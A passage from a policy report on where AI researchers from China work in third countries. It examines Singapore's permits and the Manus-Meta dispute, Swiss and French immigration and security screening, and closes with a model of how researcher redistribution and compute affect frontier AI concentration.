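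The Carnegie Endowment could probably answer much of this from its existing records by listing where everyone with a first degree from China and a doctorate from Canada or Australia now works. The numbers would be small, perhaps a few dozen people for Australia, so combining data from several years of the conference would help. The other gap is students who applied to Toronto or Sydney but never arrived, which visa records by field would fill.

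## Singapore

Outside China and the United States, Singapore is probably the country best placed to host AI researchers from China. Its universities teach in English, about three-quarters of its citizens are ethnic Chinese, and its government is on good terms with both Washington and Beijing. If even Singapore can host only a few hundred leading researchers, or cannot shield them from the two larger powers, most other small countries will find it harder to host or protect them.

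### Two universities in the top twenty

The Carnegie Endowment ranked the National University of Singapore (NUS) 25th among institutions at the 2022 NeurIPS conference and 13th in 2025. Nanyang Technological University (NTU) rose from 29th to 16th. The ranking includes companies such as Google, so it must be based on where authors work or study, not where they earned their first degree.

A rise of 12 or 13 places may partly reflect the fall of other institutions, such as Google, Microsoft and Meta, over these years rather than rapid growth. The 2022 sample was also much smaller. At 25th place, NUS probably had at most a few dozen authors in it, so a handful more or fewer could have moved it several places.

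The number of authors is firmer evidence. The 2025 sample included 271 authors working in Singapore and 312 in Britain, which has about 11 times the population. Singapore had roughly 44 sampled authors per million people, compared with about ten in the United States.

The number of researchers from China among the 271 is much less certain, because the ranking counts authors of every origin. If they made up almost a quarter, as they did across all third countries, Singapore would have about 60 of them. If they made up half, which is plausible given Singapore's language and location, it would have about 135, more than a fifth of all the researchers from China working in third countries.

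Counting researchers by first degree also misses some Chinese citizens in Singapore. NUS and NTU have long admitted undergraduates from China, and the data count those graduates as Singaporean. Many foreign undergraduates accept a government tuition grant that requires them to work in Singapore for three years after graduating. The figures for researchers from China include neither the arrival nor the later departure of the Chinese citizens among them.

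### What could explain the rise

Singapore's languages and its closeness to China make it attractive to researchers leaving the country. A researcher can work in English and speak Mandarin in many shops and clinics. Beijing is about six hours away by air and in the same time zone, so keeping in touch with parents or former colleagues is easier than from California. Since February 2024, Chinese and Singaporean citizens have been able to visit each other's countries for up to 30 days without a visa.

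Of these advantages, only the visa exemption changed between 2022 and 2025. They may explain why a student who has ruled out the United States chooses Singapore over Toronto, but something else must have changed to produce a rise. In the 2019 survey, few researchers saw a serious chance of moving to Singapore, so its location alone had not made it a popular destination.

Research funding fits the timing better. In 2017, the government set up AI Singapore, a national programme for AI research and training. Professors who arrived in the following years would have had doctoral students publishing by 2025.

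The newer national AI strategy, published in December 2023, probably came too late to matter much. It set a target of 15,000 AI practitioners, about three times as many as Singapore had then. Most of them will apply AI in companies and public agencies rather than write NeurIPS papers. In January 2026 the government promised more than S$1 billion (about US$770 million) for public AI research up to 2030. That could pay for many more professors and students, but it could not have affected NeurIPS in December 2025.

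### Work passes for experts and everyone else

Singapore has no lottery for skilled workers and no annual limit on its main professional permit, the Employment Pass. In January 2023 it added the Overseas Networks and Expertise Pass for the highest earners. When the pass opened, applicants needed a fixed salary of at least S$30,000 a month, or about US$280,000 a year, but people with outstanding research achievements could qualify without it.

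The pass lasts five years and belongs to the worker rather than the employer, so a researcher can change jobs or start a company while teaching. A spouse can also get permission to work, which would help with the family problems that many foreign graduates in the United States described to CSET. A DeepSeek specialist earning 10 million yuan a year would make several times the salary threshold, but most new doctoral graduates would not meet it.

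AI researchers from China need an Employment Pass to work in Singapore. Its rules reflect a long-standing concern in Singapore that foreigners take professional jobs from citizens and that some employers prefer to hire people from their own countries. Since September 2023, most applicants have had to score at least 40 points. They can earn up to 20 points on each of four criteria: their pay, their qualifications, how many local professionals the employer has, and how few of its professionals share the applicant's nationality. People in listed shortage occupations, which included AI engineers when the system began, can earn another 20.

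The nationality rule penalises the mostly Chinese team that a Chinese start-up would bring. A Chinese AI engineer with a degree from a leading university and a good but not exceptional salary could score 90 at a local bank with few Chinese employees. At a relocated start-up where most professionals are Chinese and few are local, she would score exactly 40, the minimum needed to pass, with 20 points for her degree, ten for her salary and ten for working in a shortage occupation. The shortage bonus is halved when a third of the staff share the applicant's nationality. With a slightly lower salary, she would fail.

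Employers can avoid the points test by paying a new hire above a set salary, which was S$22,500 a month when the system began. The rules therefore hardly constrain a rich company hiring a few experts, but they matter more to a university laboratory or young company that wants to hire many recent graduates from China.

The work passes are more generous than American work visas, but they probably explain little of the rise in the rankings, because doctoral students enter on student passes and both changes took effect only in 2023. The work passes should have more influence on whether those students stay.

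### Offices that may or may not employ researchers

A graduate who wants to stay also needs an employer, and many foreign companies have offices in Singapore. *Is Singapore still South-east Asia's headquarters haven?* (Leow, 2026) reports that headquarters and professional services made up 62.5 percent of the business spending that companies committed to in Singapore in 2025. That figure covers all industries, and a regional headquarters mostly needs managers, lawyers and sales staff, so it may have no jobs for someone who trains models.

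Some Chinese companies may be in Singapore mainly on paper. *Manus to Meta*, in the newsletter taocomms, notes that Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese model developers listed in Hong Kong, both have Singapore entities in their group structures.

American companies have begun to offer research jobs as well. Microsoft's Asian research laboratory and Google DeepMind announced teams in Singapore in 2025. Joining one could give a researcher from China access to an American company's models and compute without an American visa. But these teams are new and small compared with the companies' laboratories in the United States.

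### The Manus case

The start-up Manus moved its researchers to Singapore, and its case shows the benefits and limits of relocating. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for a user. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in Beijing in 2022 and launched the agent in March 2025. The next month it raised $75 million from Benchmark, an American venture capital firm.

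In July 2025 the company behind Manus announced that it had moved its office to Singapore. It dismissed most of its staff in China and relocated about 40 core technical employees, according to Yicai Global's *China to Look Into Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus, Ministry Says*. It already had a legal presence in Singapore. Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots* gives the registration number of the Singapore company that runs Manus, which begins with 2023, the year the company was registered.

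The company had several reasons to move. Its agent relied mainly on Anthropic's Claude, which is not available in China. Gordon (2026) adds in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal shows how far* that American rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI, and that the US Treasury was reportedly examining Benchmark's stake. A Singaporean company might also be able to buy advanced Nvidia chips more easily.

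On December 29, 2025, Manus announced that it was joining Meta in a deal worth about $2 billion. Meta said Manus would close its remaining operations in China. China's commerce ministry announced on January 8 that it would assess the acquisition, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*.

In his *Written reply to PQ on review on local AI start-up Manus' acquisition* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong told Parliament in February that Singapore's competition authority was not reviewing the deal, and that selling to a larger company was a common way for start-up investors to cash out.

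In March, Chinese officials summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from Singapore to a meeting in Beijing. The officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026).

On April 27 China's economic planning agency prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and ordered the companies to undo it. The announcement, as published in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), is one sentence long and gives no reasons. By then Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team, and investors had reportedly received their money.

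Meta began the separation by cutting Manus staff off from its internal data at the start of June, as The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reports. Manus resumed independent operations on September 1 with its founders in charge. Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reports that Manus's earlier shareholders, including Tencent and the investment firms ZhenFund and HSG, had bought Meta's shares in the company for $2 billion.

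In October Manus raised more than $500 million at a reported valuation of $4 billion. The private equity firm Boyu Capital led the round, and Tencent also invested. The founders may therefore not have lost money, but they lost the buyer they had chosen and, for several months, were not free to go home to Singapore.

It is less clear how Singaporean the company still is. In June it was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) calls it a Chinese start-up. In August, Xiao told staff that he planned to return to Singapore soon, and the Financial Times reported that China intended to lift the travel ban, according to 信報財經新聞's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. It is also unclear whether officials have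 since lifted the ban.

### How far China's reach extends

Chinese regulators could claim authority over a sale between an American buyer and a Singaporean company because they look at where a business comes from, not only where it is registered. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, calls this principle "substance over form". Under it, moving the parent company abroad does not end Chinese jurisdiction if engineers developed the core technology in China, or if key staff and data keep close links to the country. The officials did not publish their motives, but Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, infers that they worried about losing technology, data and skilled people, and about a company restructuring itself to avoid their rules.

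Chinese state media presented the decision as narrower. An article by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, is titled *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition is not a prohibition on AI companies going abroad*. The order of events partly supports this, since China did not stop Manus from moving its engineers in the summer of 2025 and acted only when an American technology company tried to buy the whole business.

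The investment rules that China used in the Manus case apply to deals, so they don't affect an ordinary researcher who leaves Tsinghua for a post at NUS and has no company to sell. The reported travel controls on AI staff at private companies are a greater risk to such a researcher, but mostly before leaving China or on a visit home. Chinese officials could hold the Manus founders Xiao and Ji because they went to Beijing, and a researcher with elderly parents in China can't easily avoid going back.

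Singapore offers limited protection from foreign law enforcement. *Written reply to PQ on protecting Singapore-domiciled companies from foreign regulatory overreach* (Gan, August 2026) states that a foreign state would breach Singapore's sovereignty if it enforced its laws there without consent. Chinese police therefore can't arrest a founder at an office in Singapore. But Gan also said that companies should obey the laws of every country where they operate, and that Singapore helps foreign investigations where its own law allows.

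Singaporean minister Chee Hong Tat said in July that China had broken no local law by blocking the Meta-Manus deal and that Singapore respected the security concerns of both China and the United States, according to Caixin's *Singapore Says China Didn’t Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal* (2026). Founders who move to Singapore therefore cannot count on its government to take up a dispute with Beijing.

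Gordon expects some Chinese founders to respond by setting up abroad from the start. By Zhou's reasoning, China would have a weaker claim on a company whose technology, data and staff had never been in China. Singapore could gain because these founders would hire their first researchers there instead of moving an existing team.

### Chips, models and Washington

American rules also affect what researchers in Singapore can do. AI research there depends largely on American chips and models, and the United States suspects that some companies use Singapore to get controlled chips to China. In the best-known case, American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company, over suspected violations of export controls. Singapore's police and customs have also been investigating the company since February 2025.

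In November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong discussed the limits of Singapore's control over chips, as Yew (2026) reported in *S’pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position*. Singapore can monitor chips installed on its territory and help American officials check them. But its companies record sales of far more chips that go to other countries, and some of those chips never enter Singapore. Wong said the government has "no control, no visibility" over how buyers elsewhere use them.

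Singapore's government tries to satisfy Washington without enforcing American law. Shanmugam says in *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* that Singapore investigates only breaches of its own laws. However, the Ministry of Trade and Industry says in *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* that it will act against companies that use deception to evade controls they are subject to. A company that lies about where its chips are going can therefore face legal action in both Singapore and the United States.

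Washington might restrict chip sales to all of Singapore because of what a few traders did. Wong is confident that the country can get the chips it needs. If he were wrong, laboratories at NUS and NTU could run fewer experiments, and the universities would lose some of their appeal to researchers however much the government spent on professors.

Access to models is also outside Singapore's control. In 2026, a temporary American order barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information then said in *MDDI's response to PQ on continued frontier AI access for Singapore* that export controls and geopolitics would continue to affect what the country could use. The ministry plans to work with several providers, which is sensible for a bank or hospital but less helpful to a start-up that has built its product around one model.

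Access to Claude can depend as much on a company's ownership as on its location. Since September 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, has refused to serve companies more than half owned by companies based in China, wherever they operate. Manus moved to Singapore, where it could use Claude, but the buyback could put that access at risk, depending on how much of Manus Chinese companies now own.

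### Staying or passing through

Singapore has about six million people, so a modest inflow would change its research community. If one in ten of the researchers from China in the American part of the NeurIPS sample moved to Singapore, the number of authors there would rise by almost half. The universities could not create that many permanent posts quickly, and few other employers offer work training large models. A doctoral student at NUS can find an excellent supervisor but may still have to look for the next job in Beijing or California.

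The ranking of NUS and NTU can't show how often researchers leave Singapore, because new students can replace them. Some who leave later return, as Dacheng Tao did, but few can choose between countries as freely as he could.

National service is another reason for families to hesitate before settling. Singapore requires two years of it from sons who become permanent residents through their parents, so a researcher with a young son may prefer to renew a work pass and keep the option of leaving. Researchers who become citizens can apply for an American work visa reserved for Singaporeans, so settling in Singapore, as in Canada or Australia, can make it easier to move to the United States later.

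## Switzerland and France

Switzerland and France lack most of the advantages that bring researchers from China to Singapore. Few people in either country speak Chinese, daily life is mostly in German or French, and the flight to Beijing takes ten hours or more. Some universities and laboratories also check applicants for links to China's military. But both countries are strong in science, and companies in Zurich and Paris offer work on large AI models. If good work were enough to attract researchers from China, one would expect many to come despite these obstacles.

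In the 2019 survey, Switzerland and France appealed least to people with Chinese or American first degrees. The survey predates OpenAI's Zurich office and the founding of Mistral, the best-known French AI developer.

### Europe's results at NeurIPS

Europe has trouble keeping its own researchers, with a retention rate of 60 percent in the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 count. The Swiss university ETH Zurich and Oxford were both among the top institutions in 2022 but had dropped out of the ranking by 2025.

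Yet Europe had become a slightly more attractive place to work over the same period. Judging by the study's totals, about 660 authors took their first degree in Europe, and about 265 of them had left. About 310 others had come from elsewhere, so continental Europe gained slightly more researchers than it lost.

The 60 percent retention rate is for Europe as a whole, not for Switzerland or France. A German researcher who moves to Zurich therefore counts as retained, although Germany has lost a researcher. The study lists Britain separately as a workplace. If it also does so for retention, a French graduate who joins Google DeepMind in London counts as a loss.

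ETH's fall doesn't necessarily mean its research got worse. The conference had roughly doubled in size, so a university with 50% more authors would still have lost about a quarter of its share. Chinese universities are growing much faster than ETH can.

Students may still notice the change in rank. In September 2026, Tsinghua overtook ETH for 11th place in the Times Higher Education world ranking, according to Swissinfo's *Top Swiss university loses spot to Chinese institution* (2026). ETH is still seventh in the QS ranking. A Tsinghua graduate can no longer assume that a doctorate in Zurich is a step up.

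### Permits for people from outside Europe

Many Chinese students still choose Switzerland. According to CEIAS's *Switzerland* (2026), a study by a Slovak think tank on Asia, 3,599 were enrolled across all subjects at Swiss universities in 2025/26, including 1,463 doctoral students.

The number of Chinese students at ETH rose from 271 in 2010 to 1,362 in 2023, about twice the 2018 figure. Growth averaged roughly 50 students a year before 2018 and nearly 140 a year afterwards. The timing is consistent with students choosing ETH over universities in the United States, which began restricting Chinese students in 2018. Low tuition is another possible reason. Swiss public universities charge no more than 3,100 francs (about $3,500) a semester, according to Swissinfo's *How a top Swiss university is screening Chinese students*.

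Citizens of the European Union and of EFTA, a group of four countries that includes Switzerland, can take a Swiss job fairly freely. Everyone else needs a permit under an annual quota. The government set the 2026 quota at 8,500, with 4,500 residence permits and 4,000 short-stay permits (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council leaves third-country quotas for 2026 unchanged*, 2025). British citizens have a separate quota.

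Employers used 74 percent of Switzerland's permit quota in 2024, which left about 2,200 permits unused. A stricter condition requires employers to show first that they could not find a suitable candidate in Switzerland, the EU or EFTA.

Graduates of Swiss universities are exempt from that search if their job is of "high scientific or economic interest", as an AI researcher's job should usually be. They also get six months after their degree to look for work, but they still count against the quota (The Local, *Will Switzerland's plan to let non-EU graduates stay ever get green light?*, 2023).

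| Researcher from China | Counts against the quota | Employer must first look in Switzerland and Europe | Time allowed to look for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate from ETH | Yes | No, if the job is of high interest | Six months |
| Doctorate from Beijing, then a postdoctoral post at ETH | Yes | Yes, but not under a 2026 proposal | Six months under the proposal |
| Doctorate from Beijing, hired directly from China | Yes | Yes | None |

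The Swiss parliament has debated these graduates since 2017, when Dobler, a member, proposed letting specialists trained in Switzerland at high cost work there. The government drafted a bill to exempt them from the quota. Parliament sent it back in December 2023 because the upper house doubted that it complied with the constitution's article on controlling immigration.

About 4,000 people from outside Europe graduate from Swiss universities each year, more than half of them in science and technology, according to Avenir Suisse's *Reducing barriers to global talent*. If all of them stayed, their number would equal nearly half the quota, which explains some of the resistance.

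The government then looked for smaller changes. In *Förderung der Erwerbstätigkeit von Personen mit Schutzstatus S* (2025), the justice ministry (EJPD) decided against giving graduates longer to look for work because it thought six months was enough. It also rejected a separate quota for graduates because it would be hard to administer. Since April 2025, cantons have been able to approve jobs for graduates of Swiss universities without the federal migration office's consent, and the office has relaxed its criteria.

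In May 2026 the government proposed extending the exemption and the six months to postdoctoral researchers, according to EUAA's *Federal Council adopts proposal to amend the Foreign Nationals and Integration Act*. Parliament still has to approve the change. It matters for AI because China now trains many good doctoral students itself, so a growing number of its researchers could first come to Switzerland as postdocs.

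Swiss newspapers have raised concerns that Chinese students get a cheap, excellent education and then go home. Some leave by choice, but government rules also make it harder to stay. Graduates have six months to find an employer and then count against a quota. IamExpat reports that ETH and EPFL, its sister university in Lausanne, have also considered limiting foreign admissions to save money.

### How ETH Zurich screens applicants

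In October 2024 ETH published the criteria it uses to screen applicants from certain countries for security risks. It had already been screening them for several years. The rules cover master's students, doctoral students, employees and visitors, and ETH asks four questions about each of them.

1. Does the person come from a "risk country"? ETH considers nationality, place of residence and "biography".
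2. Did they study at an institution that poses a security risk? The list had 17 Chinese institutions in 2024 and 22 by June 2026.
3. Who is paying? Scholarships from a sanctioned country or an unclear source count against an applicant.
4. Is the field subject to export controls or other official supervision?

The third question affects students with Chinese state scholarships. Bloomberg's *Swiss University Applies Stricter Measures to Chinese Students* mentions media reports that recipients must sign loyalty pledges. ETH pays most of its doctoral students a salary, so a strong applicant may not need a scholarship.

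On the fourth, CEIAS reports that ETH concentrates on applied work at level 4 or above on a nine-level scale of technological readiness, where level 4 means that a technology works in the laboratory. A mathematical proof about how neural networks learn would fall below that level, but a vision system for drones probably would not. A lot of AI research falls in between, because code that works in a laboratory may need little more work before someone can use it elsewhere.

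One Chinese doctoral student, whom Swissinfo calls Wang Li, learned after enrolling in 2023 that his application had been held up because his project was in AI. ETH approved the application after his professor sent in documents describing the research. A Chinese physicist with an ETH doctorate feared that many professors would not bother to provide such documents.

The published criteria caused an outcry. More than 1,000 people registered for an information event, which ETH had to move online. Anonymous posters accused the university of racism. Weixin Zhou, a graduate teaching fellow, wrote that the rules threatened the university's reputation and its stand against discrimination. One student asked whether "biography" included a former boyfriend's job, or work that a Swiss-born applicant's parents had once done in China.

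ETH replied that it excludes nobody for their nationality and that the rules did not affect people already there (The Swiss Times' *ETH Zurich earns criticism for new rules on counterintelligence*). Its rector, Günther Dissertori, said that origin only triggers a closer look and that ETH turns someone down when it finds a "critical combination" (Swissinfo's *Swiss universities seeking ways to prevent knowledge espionage*). A spokesman gave Swissinfo the example of an applicant from a sanctioned military university who wants to study cyber security.

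Silvia Nast, ETH's head of export control, gave a more practical reason. Most ETH professors are foreigners, and an American professor in Zurich could break American law by sharing controlled technology with a student. This may be why a university in a neutral country considers other countries' sanctions.

### The first year's results and the security case

In the first year after publishing the criteria, ETH reviewed about 1,250 applications and rejected just over 80, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss universities seek to stem tech espionage after Iranian scandal*. More than nine in ten therefore passed, and the total includes Russians, Iranians and others. World Radio Switzerland's *ETH screening students on spy worries* had earlier suggested that as many as 300 Chinese applicants had been rejected, which looks too high, at least for that year.

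Screening directly keeps out few people. Its indirect effects could be larger, since the count leaves out students who never applied and those a professor passed over to avoid a delay. ETH could measure these effects by publishing how many people from each country apply in computer science each year and how long the checks take.

EPFL rejected 48 applicants on security grounds in 2025. It accepted 12 percent of Chinese applicants for master's degrees in 2024, down from 44 percent ten years earlier. Screening may have contributed to that fall, but a rise in applications for the same number of places could also have caused it. EPFL accepted 21 percent of foreign applicants as a whole, and explaining why Chinese applicants did worse would require knowing applicants' grades and subjects.

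The security risk is real, and even a few cases can do serious harm. Italy arrested Mohammad Abedini, an Iranian who had worked at EPFL for years, at America's request, and he later returned to Iran. He allegedly supplied navigation systems for Iranian drones and missiles. CEIAS describes an ETH doctoral student from China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution, whose research in Switzerland presumably helped China's defence technology.

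Some screening may also help a small country recruit researchers. In *Knowledge Security in Switzerland*, a report for the Swiss universities' association, Sudan (2025) warns that if Switzerland is not careful, partners could shut it out of international research programmes, as has already happened with some European projects. Researchers would then have one less reason to come.

Jeroen Groenewegen-Lau of MERICS, a German research institute on China, told Bloomberg that the issue is the Chinese system rather than individual students, because the system makes it hard for researchers to thrive unless they contribute to the country's strategic goals. If he is right, checking a student's past at 23 does little to predict what work they will be under pressure to do at 35, and whether they return to China matters a great deal.

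Swiss security and residence policies work against each other. ETH accepts applicants after a security check and trains them in AI for four or five years. Graduates who cannot find a suitable job within six months may then have to leave, taking with them the knowledge that the check was meant to protect. Making it easier for people who have passed screening to stay would help both recruitment and security. Some applicants would welcome the chance to stay. One student who had been preparing for more than a year to apply to ETH told Swissinfo that he hoped to leave China for good because of youth unemployment and the tense political climate.

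The universities' own plans focus on screening applicants. A working group led by Dissertori wants a security unit at every university and a national coordination centre, based on a Dutch model. Universities would share files on risky applicants, and someone rejected by one could not apply to the others. This would stop people from trying each university in turn, but a mistaken rejection by one would bar the applicant from all of them, so applicants would need a way to appeal.

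A report described in Cursor's *fraud complicates screening at universities* (2026) found that Dutch universities lack the expertise to screen people themselves. Sudan found the same weakness at many Swiss institutions. A university that cannot judge the risk of a machine-learning project will probably either accept everyone or reject anyone from a listed university, whatever its written policy.

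### Xiaohua Zhai and Zurich's American laboratories

Google, OpenAI and other American companies do AI research in Zurich, so a researcher from China can work for them without an American visa. Xiaohua Zhai, who researches models that combine images and text, has worked for three of them.

Zhai earned his first degree at Peking University in 2009 and a doctorate there in 2014, according to IQ.wiki's *Xiaohua Zhai*. His web page also lists the doctorate. He joined Google in 2015 as a software engineer and moved into research two years later. IQ.wiki lists a move to Google DeepMind in January 2023, but he probably didn't change employers, since Google merged its Brain research team into DeepMind that April. At DeepMind, he led a research group in Zurich.

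In December 2024 Zhai announced that he was moving to OpenAI with Lucas Beyer and Alexander Kolesnikov to help set up its Zurich office. Meta hired all three the next year, as reported in Tech Economy's *Meta Hires Top OpenAI Researchers as Zuckerberg Escalates Superintelligence Pursuit*. Zhai's page still lists OpenAI as his employer, and it is unclear whether he still works in Zurich.

OpenAI seems to have opened an office in Zurich because the people it wanted were there. This is encouraging for Switzerland, because it suggests that a group of experienced researchers can attract new employers. But the group can also leave together, and Meta hired the founders of OpenAI's office within a few months.

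These American offices bring Switzerland tax revenue and spending, and some of their staff may later teach at ETH or start companies. But each parent company decides what its Zurich team works on, and owns the models and most of the compute. If it closed the office, Switzerland would keep the staff at most.

A researcher from China who chooses Zurich avoids the H-1B lottery but may still be barred from some projects, because American export rules can apply there as they do in California.

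Apertus, a language model that ETH, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released in 2025, is closer to national capacity. It is well behind the frontier, but the Swiss institutions chose its data and design, trained it on a public supercomputer in Switzerland and published the result. If someone left Google's Zurich office to work on its successor, Swiss capacity would grow without any change in the migration figures.

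### French permits and protected laboratories

France has easier immigration rules than Switzerland for the same people. Its "talent" residence permit lasts up to four years and has no annual quota, and employers do not have to look for a European candidate first. A researcher needs at least a master's degree and a hosting agreement with an approved institution, while a company employee must earn above a set salary. The researcher's spouse can work too. Foreigners who finish a master's degree in France can usually stay for a year to find a job or start a company, twice as long as in Switzerland.

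France requires security checks for work in certain laboratories. A 2011 decree lets research institutions and companies designate protected areas, called *zones à régime restrictif*, to guard knowledge that could harm the country's economic interests, strengthen foreign armies or help terrorists. A protected area may be a whole laboratory or a few rooms, and some are in computer science. Anyone who wants to work in one, including French citizens, needs permission from the head of the institution, who must first consult the responsible ministry. Entering without permission is a crime.

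A researcher from China can therefore have a valid permit and a signed contract and still be unable to start work. The ministry's review can take about two months, which is bearable for a permanent post but awkward for a student on a six-month internship. Many French doctorates begin with such an internship. The government does not publish a list of the zones, so applicants may not know they need clearance until a professor tells them.

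In principle, controlling access to individual laboratories is still a better way to reconcile recruitment with security than rejecting people at admission. France can refuse someone access to a laboratory working on missile guidance and still let them study language models in another. This resembles Simon's proposal to control a defined list of sensitive subjects and leave the rest open. The advantage disappears if institutions place whole departments inside a restricted zone as a precaution. To let others judge how the system works for AI, the ministry would have to publish how many people apply for access to computer science laboratories, how many it refuses and how long they wait.

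### Who came to France

In April 2025 France launched Choose France for Science, a programme to recruit researchers working abroad. It has a budget of €100 million, and the state pays half the cost of each project, up to €2.5 million per person, according to the French Ministry of Higher Education's *The Choose France for Science initiative* (2026). Canada's programme, announced eight months later, is about ten times as large.

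By January 19, 2026, researchers had started more than 2,000 applications but submitted only 119, from which a jury chose 46 people. The French Ministry of Higher Education's *Profile of the first 46 recipients* (2026) lists 41 from institutions in the United States, including eight from Columbia University. Climate research was the most popular field.

The ministry lists 13 nationalities among the 46, including Chinese, but doesn't say how many people had each. AcademicJobs' *France Lures Dozens of US Researchers Amid Global Academic Shifts* counts 19 Americans and 13 French citizens. Campus France's *Choose France for Science* counts 33 foreigners, which also leaves 13 French citizens. The remaining 14 people had the other 11 nationalities, so between one and four were Chinese. Even if there were four and all of them worked in AI, which is unlikely, the programme would have made almost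 no difference to where researchers from China work.

The French programme offers established researchers a place to continue their work, and it appeals most to people whose funding or freedom is under threat in the United States. It was not designed to attract researchers from China, and most of those who settled in the United States have good jobs and have stayed. By June 2026 about 60 researchers had moved their work from the United States to France, the head of Campus France told The PIE News (2026). The same article reported that French doctoral enrolment was beginning to fall. If France wants researchers from China, doctoral places would probably attract more of them than grants for professors.

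Recruitment and security could conflict here, because many of the public institutions that receive these researchers have protected zones that require clearance. For most of these institutions, the same ministry pays for recruitment and handles clearance. It could check candidates before the jury decides, so that nobody leaves a job abroad before being cleared to work in a French laboratory.

### Mistral, AMI and what France owns

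Paris also has American laboratories. Meta opened one in 2015, and Google does AI research there as well. Mistral's founders came from these laboratories. Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind in 2023 to start the company with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had both worked at Meta's Paris laboratory. The three built a French company with experience gained partly at foreign ones, whereas Zurich's best-known trio moved from one American employer to another.

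Mistral decides in Paris which models to train and is buying its own compute, although foreign investors own part of it and its models trail the leading American and Chinese ones. A researcher from China who joins Mistral adds to France's AI capacity more directly than one who joins Google's Paris office.

It is hard to tell how many have done so. Mistral's technical papers list many contributors, some with Chinese names, but someone would have to trace each contributor's career, as Johnston and Zegart did for DeepSeek. One person could do this in a few weeks. Mistral also has staff in London and California, so the count should record where each person works.

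Location matters even more at Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), which Yann LeCun started after leaving Meta. LeCun is a French computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on neural networks. AMI raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build models that learn how the physical world behaves. It has its headquarters in Paris and offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore.

AMI's chief science officer, Saining Xie, is a researcher from China by the usual definition. He earned his first degree at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a doctorate in San Diego, then worked at Meta and taught at New York University. A count based on where employers are headquartered would place him in France. But AMI has an office in New York, where Xie was already working, so he could take one of the most senior research jobs at a French company without moving to France or applying for a French permit.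 France may benefit from his research through the company, but any students he trains will probably be in New York.

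## Whether redistributing researchers would change the pace or concentration of frontier AI

Current policies are unlikely to come close to doubling the number of researchers from China who work in third countries. The Carnegie Endowment's 2025 sample has roughly 600 such researchers and covers about 40 percent of the conference's authors, so third countries would need to recruit about 1,500 more. Canada's largest recruitment programme aims to attract more than 1,000 researchers, but across all fields.

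### How a doubling would change each country's share

The effect depends on where the extra 600 people would otherwise have worked.

| | 2025 | All 600 come from the United States | All 600 come from China | Both lose the same proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors in China | 40.6% | 40.6% | 34.8% | 36.1% |
| Authors in the United States | 34.2% | 28.3% | 34.2% | 32.8% |
| Authors in third countries | 25.2% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
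| Concentration index | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the last column, each country loses the same proportion of its researchers from China, or about 459 in China and 141 in the United States.

Researchers are now as concentrated as if they were split equally among 3.4 countries, and doubling the third-country group would raise that number to about four. The number is 1 divided by the concentration index, which economists use to measure how far a few companies dominate a market. Here, the index is the sum of the squares of each country's share of researchers, so it is 1 if everyone works in one country and 0.5 if two countries have half each.

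These figures are based on the assumptions that the total number of authors stays the same, nobody replaces the people who leave, and the newcomers spread across third countries in proportion to the authors already there. Continental Europe counts as one place, and the 816 authors in places the study does not list separately are divided equally among ten hypothetical countries. The distribution among third countries hardly matters, since the index would be only about 0.002 higher if all 600 people went to Singapore.

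The assumption about replacements matters more, because the American share would not fall if American universities filled the empty places with students from India or Iran. If all 600 researchers came from the United States, the country would also lose nearly half of its researchers from China. Only 13 of the 100 whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed left American institutions in six years, so a shift that large would have to come mostly from new graduates choosing differently over many years.

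Shares of authors give a first-year doctoral student the same weight as a leading researcher such as Kaiming He. They also leave out compute, which either would need to train a frontier model.

### How researchers and compute combine

A production function is a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard one to AI research:

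F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, K is the compute available for research and L is researchers' labor. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, a developer short of chips can largely make up for the shortage by hiring people who design smaller and better experiments. If σ is below 1, the extra people soon have to wait for chips. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

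The next table shows what happens when a developer doubles its researchers and buys no more compute, with γ set at 0.5.

| Compute per researcher before hiring | Easy substitution (σ = 2) | Difficult substitution (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the standard amount | +63% | +11% |
| The standard amount | +46% | +33% |
| Four times the standard amount | +30% | +67% |

In the first row, K is 0.25 and L rises from 1 to 2. When σ is 2, ρ is 0.5, and research effort rises from (0.5 × √0.25 + 0.5 × √1)² = 0.56 to (0.5 × √0.25 + 0.5 × √2)² = 0.92. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and research effort rises only from 1/(0.5/0.25 + 0.5/1) = 0.40 to 1/(0.5/0.25 + 0.5/2) = 0.44.

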